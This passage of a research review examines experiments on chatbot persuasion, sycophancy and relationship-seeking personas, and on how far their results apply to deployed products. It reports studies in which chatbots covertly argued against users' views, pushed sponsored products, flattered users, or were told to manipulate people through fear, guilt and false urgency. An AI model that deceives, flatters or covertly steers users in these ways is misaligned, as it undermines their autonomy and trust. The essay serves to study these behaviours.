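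| One live chat | People bring their own problems and shape the conversation | Everyone reads different text, and nobody has time to get used to the chatbot |
| Weeks of assigned chats | Habit, attachment and boredom have time to develop | Many people drop out, and the daily chat becomes a paid duty |
| Field experiment | People act where they normally would, and researchers can record what they do afterwards | Few people agree to take part, and researchers control and measure less |

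A study's setting can change its results. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect on how right participants felt was half as large in their live study as in their first vignette study. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the engagement advantage of relationship-seeking chatbots shrank over four weeks.

A field experiment isn't the most realistic choice for every question. Researchers can learn more about attachment from a month of paid conversations with a chatbot than from a field experiment in which participants exchange three messages with one. A field experiment is most natural when participants don't know they are in it, as in the one the Zurich researchers ran on Reddit without participants' consent.

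### Which way does each gap push the estimate?

Payment keeps people in conversations they would otherwise leave, such as one with an adviser that keeps criticising them. Studies therefore probably exaggerate the effects of unpleasant or pushy personas. They may understate the effects of pleasant ones, because participants want to finish the survey, while someone who enjoys being flattered at home can carry on for hours. Researchers can reduce both problems by paying the same amount however long people chat and treating the length of the chat as an outcome.

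Researchers also choose the topic, usually one on which the personas will differ. Naveed and Fain also capped each policy discussion at seven turns and had software check every message for relevance before the chatbot received it. Rules like these give each participant a good chance of encountering the persona's trait. In ordinary use the trait may seldom matter, since a flattering persona and a neutral one will convert ounces to grams in much the same way. An estimate from a chosen topic is therefore too high as an average over everything people do with a chatbot, though it may be about right for conversations on that topic. A short cap could lower the estimate if the trait takes time to build up.

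How firmly people already hold their views also matters. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 American adults talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions on British policy issues by about 9 points, also on a 100-point scale. The models and countries differed, but most people have probably thought harder about presidential candidates than about the details of a policy. Researchers who want a typical effect could sample topics from what people really ask chatbots, or leave the topic open in one arm.

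A study chatbot usually starts with no history. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for a year may trust it more than a new user would, so a first session could understate its influence. Or they may have learned to discount its flattery, which would make the study's estimate too high. Conlon and Schwardmann provide some support for the second possibility, since the frequent AI users in their study converged more than the others did. A few weeks of ordinary use before the persona begins would help, as would a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions.

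Participants who guess the hypothesis may try to confirm it, or they may resist because they feel manipulated. Researchers can hide the hypothesis, show each person only one persona and ask at the end what people thought the study was about. A better option is to tell a random half the purpose and see whether the effect changes. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar comparison, which shows that knowing the purpose doesn't always protect people, at least when they are shopping. Its chatbot tried to sell sponsored products. Even when researchers labelled these products and warned people that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored products first, 26.8% did.

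Some participants use AI to write their answers. If the same outside model answers for people in both arms, the arms will look more alike than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and kept the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Naveed and Fain blocked pasting in their email-writing study. Blocking pasting doesn't stop anyone from retyping an AI's answer, and it also prevents things ordinary users do all the time, such as pasting in the message that started a quarrel.

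The last gap is that outcomes are mostly self-reports taken minutes after the chat. These are likely to overstate lasting effects, since less than half of the persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured remained a month later. Participants may also answer out of politeness to the researchers, so some teams give them a decision in which they can give up money. One experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations of real money to Save the Children. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers could keep the product they had chosen or take cash, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded valued their choice at least as much as those who had only seen sponsored products listed first. However, participants still make these decisions straight after the conversation.

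### A month of assigned chats

Several weeks of use made the trial by Fang and colleagues, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, more realistic, but parts of it were still artificial. The text chatbot was the default ChatGPT, while hidden prompts made the neutral voice professional and the engaging voice more expressive and responsive. Depending on their arm, participants either talked about anything they liked or received a daily prompt, which was personal (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped technology).

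The differences between the arms were small. With daily usage held constant, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence than people with text, and people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier on a 1-to-4 scale than people who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. However, holding usage constant brings some self-selection back into the voice figures.

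The result that drew the most attention compares heavier with lighter users. Each additional standard deviation of daily time was associated with 0.10 points more dependence and 0.03 points more loneliness, or about 0.14 and 0.04 standard deviations of the starting scores. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. To find out whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to randomize it, for example by asking half of the participants to chat for five minutes a day and half for twenty.

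Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, because the questions make little sense to someone who hasn't used the chatbot. Any dependence that formed in that week became part of the baseline, which the analysis adjusted for, so the dependence figures leave it out.

The final sample includes 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers paid $100 for completing the study and excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent fewer than ten messages per session on average or returned a survey late. Ordinary users stop when they find a chatbot dull, but the results leave out participants who stopped. If dropout rates differed between arms, the arms could also have become less comparable.

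There was also little heavy use during the month. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required five, and the researchers monitored for extreme use and found none. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. The trial is therefore better evidence about a small daily task than about people who seek out a chatbot for hours.

### Asking strangers on Reddit

Researchers can also deploy the chatbot on platforms people already use. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* presents open-source software for doing this with consent. Researchers first list users based on their recent activity. A bot then invites them, preferably through the moderators' message system, and identifies itself as a bot. Those who answer "yes" are randomly assigned to a chatbot or to a control group that receives no further messages. The software stores the conversations and can record what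 participants post before and afterwards.

Participants consent before they are randomly assigned, so the control group also consists of people who were willing to chat. This keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to such people.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the software to test whether a chatbot could persuade people who had posted insults or threats to behave better. They approached the moderators of 58 forums, and seven forums took part. The bot invited 7,393 users, and 893 (12%) consented to take part without pay. It held 553 conversations, with a median of three messages from each side.

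Many users took the bot seriously, and some expressed regret. But Foote and colleagues found no significant difference from the control group over the following month in how toxic people's comments were, whether moderators removed any, or how much people posted.

The study doesn't establish that chatbot persuasion fails outside the laboratory, because it differs from laboratory work in several ways. The participants had broken a forum's rules, the outcome was behaviour instead of opinion, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Foote and colleagues say that they can't tell which difference mattered. The study could also have missed a small benefit. By the rule of 16/d² people per group, splitting all 893 people into two equal groups would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d were about 0.19 or more. The actual groups were smaller, because the researchers analysed two waves separately,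 with several chatbots in each. Running the same chatbot with paid volunteers and with Reddit users, and measuring both opinions and later comments, would help to separate the explanations.

The wording of an invitation may affect who takes part. In the first wave, the invitation mentioned the removed comment, and 20% of users consented. In the second, it asked more generally about how they interacted on Reddit, and 9% consented. Hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and reflective ones rose from 12% to 34%. Foote and colleagues credit the gentler approach of the second wave. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign users to the waves, so the milder invitation may also have attracted less hostile people.

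### Receiving a message and accepting it

Low consent rates matter most when the question is how far a chatbot could sway a whole population. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter first has to receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they require every participant to receive the message.

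The chatbot did about as well on acceptance as existing campaign material. In the first experiment, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a 5-point index of support for such policies, the chatbot raised the average by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points, respectively. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, three issues and real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements, also found no advantage for the chatbot.

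To study the first step, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with the chatbot. One version offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, which is 0.88%. The average effect on everyone who sees the invitation is

share who chat × effect among those who chat,

provided that the invitation itself changes nobody's mind. Chen and colleagues put the lasting effect of a conversation at about 5 percentage points of support, so this gives

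0.0088 × 5 ≈ 0.044 points.

If 100,000 people saw the advertisement, about 880 would chat, and those chats would produce 44 additional supporters. Using the effect measured straight after the chat, about 13 points, would raise that number only to about 115. An effect that would look impressive in a survey produces few additional supporters here because about 99 in 100 people who see the advertisement never start a chat.

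Chen and colleagues then compared costs. Their calculation divides the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, recruited by an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
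| Chat, recruited by a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, recruited through the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75, from the later journal version.

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, in their calculation because real campaigns often have very small effects. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. With the median answer, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and its cost per persuaded voter about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would be about $340 to $530. Chen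 and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. So I would not conclude from these figures that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters.

Their finding about scale is more reliable. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube video ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, even at the 1% rate.

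Newer models have improved the second step. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people. On the same tuition question, four models raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But these participants also had to receive the message. If 0.88% of people agree to chat, the extra 6.8 points raise average support among everyone invited by only 0.06 points.

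A chatbot that people already use could try to persuade them without first inviting them to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on this kind of persuasion. For eight weeks, participants used either an unmodified chatbot or one that covertly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The modified chatbot argued only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, such as in a conversation about the economy. At the end, some participants with the unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

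The eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. This is the most direct comparison so far between a survey chat and something like ordinary use. The two conditions differed in more than realism, because the covert chatbot also had to hide its purpose and wait for a chance to raise the subject. Fading of the effect over time probably explains only part of the gap. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted, as in the work by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.14 standard deviations would remain, about four times the covert effect. Researchers could separate the other causes by having the everyday chatbot raise the subject openly and measuring attitudes some weeks later.

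### Is attitude change the wrong thing to measure?

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that the problem is more basic than unrealistic settings. According to the paper, most studies define persuasion as a short-term change of attitude, measured by surveys before and after one conversation. In communication research, persuasion also includes what people later do, whether a new belief lasts and how they look for information afterwards. The paper adds that experiments treat the chatbot as the same stimulus for everyone, although one person may see it as an expert and another may think it speaks for a company.

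In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a chatbot argued against participants' conspiracy theories. The transcripts show that some participants resisted because they found the chatbot naive. One told the chatbot that it took anything written down as the truth. A survey that records only belief before and after the chat would miss this reason.

Wardle and colleagues accept that randomized trials give researchers control and let them infer causes, and they want trials to continue alongside other methods. This control is the main defense of trials against their critique. Fang and colleagues' comparison of heavy and light users has the longer time span and everyday outcomes that the critics ask for, but it can't show cause and effect.

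The complaint about outcomes is fair, and researchers can address it while keeping random assignment. Chen and colleagues went back to participants after five weeks, and Foote and colleagues followed a month of real comments. The transcripts are harder to interpret. Perhaps no argument would have persuaded the people who call a chatbot naive, and their opinion of it is an excuse for not changing their minds rather than the reason. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of participants how the chatbot checks its claims, then seeing whether fewer of them call it naive and whether more of them change their minds.

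## Do the results apply to deployed products?

An experiment that closely matches ordinary use may still test a chatbot that no company sells. The experiment's result predicts a product's effect on people only if the product shows the trait being studied about as strongly as the persona did, in similar conversations with similar users.

Suppose that in the invented study of quarrels, readers score from 0 to 10 how far each chatbot sides with the user. The neutral adviser scores 2, the agreeing adviser 9 and a popular product 5. People average 4.4 on the certainty scale with the neutral adviser and 5.0 with the agreeing one. If certainty rises evenly with the dose, the product would leave people at

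4.4 + 0.6 × (5 − 2)/(9 − 2) ≈ 4.66,

which is less than half of the persona's effect. But effects need not rise evenly. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate dose, so a moderately warm product could affect people more than the most extreme persona did.

The topic of conversation mattered in that trial. The estimated risk of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less rose from one extra case per 23 people to one per 11 when the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional and personal matters. Only 4% of the sample had turned to AI for companionship or support daily in the past year, so an average over all participants is a poor guide to what happens to those people.

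### Placing personas against the market

Kirk and colleagues compared their personas with released models on one scale. They sent 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. They scored their steered Llama model the same way at all five doses, which let them convert any model's score into a value of λ. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39).

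Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. In the team's earlier tests, one unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points on a similar scale, so the trend equals roughly 0.4 units of λ a year. At that pace the median would rise from 0.28 to 0.5, the dose that produced the most attachment, in about seven months. The ratings stop in 2025, so it is unclear whether the rise continued. Models may also get the same score for different behaviours, such as joking or claiming to have had a childhood.

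Cheng and colleagues compared their live chatbots with commercial models on the participants' conversations. At each turn, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversation so far and collected the reply each would have written. Both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic persona and far more often than the disapproving one.

Using real messages on the study's own topic makes this a close match, but it has two weaknesses. After the first turn, the commercial model is continuing a conversation in which a persona has already taken a side, and it may take the same side to stay consistent with those earlier replies. The endorsement rate also leaves out replies without an explicit verdict. The rate is 80% for a chatbot that endorses the user in 80 of 100 replies and condemns the user in 20, but it is also 80% for one that endorses in 8, condemns in 2 and stays noncommittal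 in 90.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested more of the market, sending their 60 standard opening messages, with the same system prompt as in their experiment, to 102 other models from 17 companies. They used Claude to count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. Their default-like chatbot was fairly typical, though more sycophantic than 73.5% of the models. Their more sycophantic persona exceeded all 102.

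The sycophantic persona in the study by Cheng and colleagues matched commercial models, while the one in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann was more sycophantic than every one of them. The two personas share little except the label, and Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic arm corresponds to Conlon and Schwardmann's default-like arm. The difference between the default-like arm and no chat is therefore the relevant result for existing products. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic arm shows what might happen if companies made their models more sycophantic than any had by September 2026.

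### Why one trend rises and the other is flat

Conlon and Schwardmann found that the earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but that sycophancy has not changed significantly since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77). Their separate ratings of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either. How can models become more relationship-seeking without becoming more sycophantic, when steering or training them to be warm also increases sycophancy?

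One possible explanation is that companies changed the two traits separately. A model can ask about the user's day and make jokes while giving the same balance of arguments about a savings plan. The prompts also differed. Kirk and colleagues used prompts written to reveal relationship-seeking, including requests for emotional support, while Conlon and Schwardmann asked about economic decisions, where there is less occasion for friendship.

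Differences in measurement may also explain some of the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann gave every model the same instructions, including a request for short replies, which may have hidden differences between the models' usual styles. Their judge found no arguments on either side in 26.9% of cases. They scored these cases as a neutral 50%, which brings the models' scores closer together. Kirk and colleagues used a different judge and rubric. Having both judges score one set of replies from the same models would show whether the traits have really moved apart.

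An average yearly trend can also miss sudden changes. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had drawn public complaints for being too sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues note that they tested a version of GPT-4o from before that update. An experimental persona matched to ChatGPT in one month could have been very different from it the next.

### Do users want more sycophancy?

If people prefer sycophantic chatbots, competition may push products towards the stronger personas. Cheng and colleagues expect this because, in their live study, participants' willingness to return was 0.61 points higher on a 7-point scale for the sycophantic chatbot than for the other one. But the other chatbot told participants that they had behaved badly, so the result shows only that people prefer approval to condemnation.

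Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people a fairer choice. Participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected from random picking. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Because more than half chose the sycophantic chatbot from all three, a majority would presumably also have chosen it over either of the others alone.

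Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference. After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyment from 1 to 5, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. Extra sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by 0.07 points, enjoyment ratings by 0.03 points and the share who wanted the same chatbot by 1.5 percentage points. The last effect is not significant at the 5% level, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 percentage points, so a preference for more sycophancy is unlikely. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised all three measures by roughly three times as much as sycophancy lowered them.

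Much of the conflict comes from the studies comparing different chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one whose replies had been edited to remove approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a very sycophantic chatbot with one that already took the user's side. Both results fit a pattern in which people's preference for a chatbot rises with its sycophancy up to about the level of existing products, then falls. Engagement rose and fell in a similar way as relationship-seeking increased.

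The topics also differed. People who bring a personal problem may want to feel understood, while people who have to forecast a company's earnings want help. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to talk to an AI about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen to talk to one about moral tasks.

Another difference is that participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues had tried every option before they chose, while those in the other study knew only the chatbot they had just used. The "different" chatbot they could choose instead had another prompt and another underlying model. However, their choice had a small chance of taking effect, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. To find the level of sycophancy at which preference peaks, researchers could let people try a neutral, a default-like and a very sycophantic chatbot on both kinds of topic, then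 give them the one they pick.

Even in a well-designed test, people's choices after a short chat may poorly predict what they will want later. Relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their advantage in engagement within a month, so a company that tests only first impressions could make its product warmer than its regular users like.

### A developer's test of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

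Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum of money between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. About a third talked to a version of Gemini that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a version that had a covert goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or make up information. The rest read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views by donating bonus money to a campaign group, investing it or spending it on a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned in the debriefing.

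A language model checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. When language models played the participants, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. A developer that tested only with simulated users would have expected rates more than double those in conversations with real people.

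The table shows participants' responses as percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on changing sides include only people who initially opposed the side the chatbot or cards favoured.

| Domain and outcome | One-sided cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
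| Finance: moved most of the money to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy topics, the version told to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often, but no outcome differed significantly between the two versions. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to predict how many people's minds a model will change. A chatbot can also answer questions and explain how a fund works, so the large gap between the chatbots and the cards doesn't measure manipulation either.

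Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. Nobody randomized the individual techniques, so they may not have caused these differences. For example, Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

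The results varied widely by domain. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was no better than the cards at getting people to switch, and it was significantly worse at strengthening a preference they already had (50% against 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the supplied information, which fits with participants rating the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable. But the health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so part of the difference between domains may come from the cards rather than the chatbot.

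Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants more often committed to an action in the policy and health studies, for instance, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combine all three arms, including the people who only read cards, so they show that participants in different countries responded differently to the study as a whole. They don't show that Gemini was more persuasive in one country than in another. To establish that, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the chatbot and card results across countries.

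Both chatbots in the study had a covert goal, so 8.8% is not the rate of manipulation in everyday use of Gemini. The experiment is better evidence of what a business or campaign could achieve by giving Gemini such a goal.

### When companies replace the model

Many of the main findings come from older models. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues steered Llama 3.1. By September 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, the models behind leading chat products included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

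Conlon and Schwardmann ran one of the few direct tests of whether an effect persists when the model changes, randomly assigning each chat to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. With the default-like prompt, choices converged by 0.18 standard deviations with the older model and 0.24 with the newer one, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of the more sycophantic persona differed more between the models. GPT-5.2 may have more fully followed the instruction to build confidence, which would make the same prompt a stronger treatment.

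This suggests that researchers should expect a prompt's effect to change from one model to the next, and should try to carry over the relationship between dose and effect instead. They could measure that relationship once with people, then send each new model a standard set of messages to find its dose. Across the tasks and personas in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments in the first reply went with 0.007 standard deviations less convergence. Suppose a new default model gives 74% supporting arguments instead of 64%. The prediction would be

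0.22 − 10 × 0.007 = 0.15

standard deviations of convergence, at a cost of 60 messages and no new participants.

The forecast could easily be wrong. The slope comes mainly from differences between tasks, and the tasks differ in more than how one-sided the chatbot was. Conlon and Schwardmann also propose that people discount the amount of flattery they have come to expect. If so, a more sycophantic product might weaken convergence at first, then lose this effect as users get used to it. A small new experiment for each generation of models would show whether the forecasts still hold.

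A newer model may change more than the dose. It may refuse to play the persona, as GPT-5.2 did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. It may also give more accurate information or better arguments at the same level of flattery.

### Memory, voice and settings

Deployed products have features that most experiments leave out. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation in their three-week study, and participants still felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. A product that keeps the chat history might strengthen that feeling.

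Kirk and colleagues tested memory by giving half of the chatbots summaries of earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with summaries and 33.0 without. Memory had no significant effect on how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It did move people 3.0 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and 4.5 points towards thinking AI seems conscious. The effects may have been small because friendly chatbots seem to remember people anyway. Even without summaries, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 13.2 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones. The summaries also covered only a month, and a product can accumulate much more over years.

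There is less evidence on voice. The month-long trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found only small differences between text and two voices, but participants used the chatbot little each day. The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues used text alone. A voice can express warmth through tone and timing, so measuring the dose from a transcript may underestimate it for a spoken product.

Results are also harder to apply to products that let users choose the chatbot's tone, because different users will get different amounts of warmth. Kirk and colleagues note that major companies now let people pick between friendly and professional styles. People who like warmth will select it, and the effect on them may be larger or smaller than an experiment's average. Researchers could measure this by asking everyone which style they want and then assigning styles at random. They could then use the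 effect among people who wanted the warm chatbot to assess an optional setting, and the average over everyone to assess a new default.

### What developers could add

Developers can run experiments that outside researchers cannot. They could randomly vary the default tone of a real product and use their usage data to measure how often people ask for personal advice, how long they stay and how many change the tone themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had reached one billion weekly users by 2026. Detecting an effect of d = 0.02 takes 40,000 people per arm by the rule of 16/d², a tiny fraction of those users.

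Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples. If a warmer version raised the rate of some serious harm from 10 to 12 in every 100,000 users, a trial would need about 4.4 million people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No academic study could recruit that many. A large company could, but it would expose millions of people to a change it suspected of being harmful. The company could avoid adding to the risk by testing a less sycophantic version against the current product.

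A large experiment doesn't help if the company measures the wrong outcome. Time spent and thumbs-up ratings show what users like, and in many of these experiments people liked a chatbot that had no detectable benefit for them. A company would have to get consent from a random sample of users in each arm and ask them about their relationships, beliefs and well-being, ideally months later. Comparing heavy with light users instead would bring back self-selection.

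Developers have published some randomized studies since 2025, including OpenAI's trial with MIT. Google DeepMind reported results on manipulation when it released Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues later described the methods and published their testing materials. Both teams recruited participants instead of studying people's ordinary use of the products.

Outside researchers could learn more about deployed products if companies published when they changed each default prompt and model. Researchers could then compare users just before and just after a change, such as the withdrawal of the sycophantic ChatGPT update. That comparison is weaker than random assignment because other things change at the same time. If a company first introduced the change to a random subset of users and shared the results for both groups, researchers would have a randomized experiment on the product itself.
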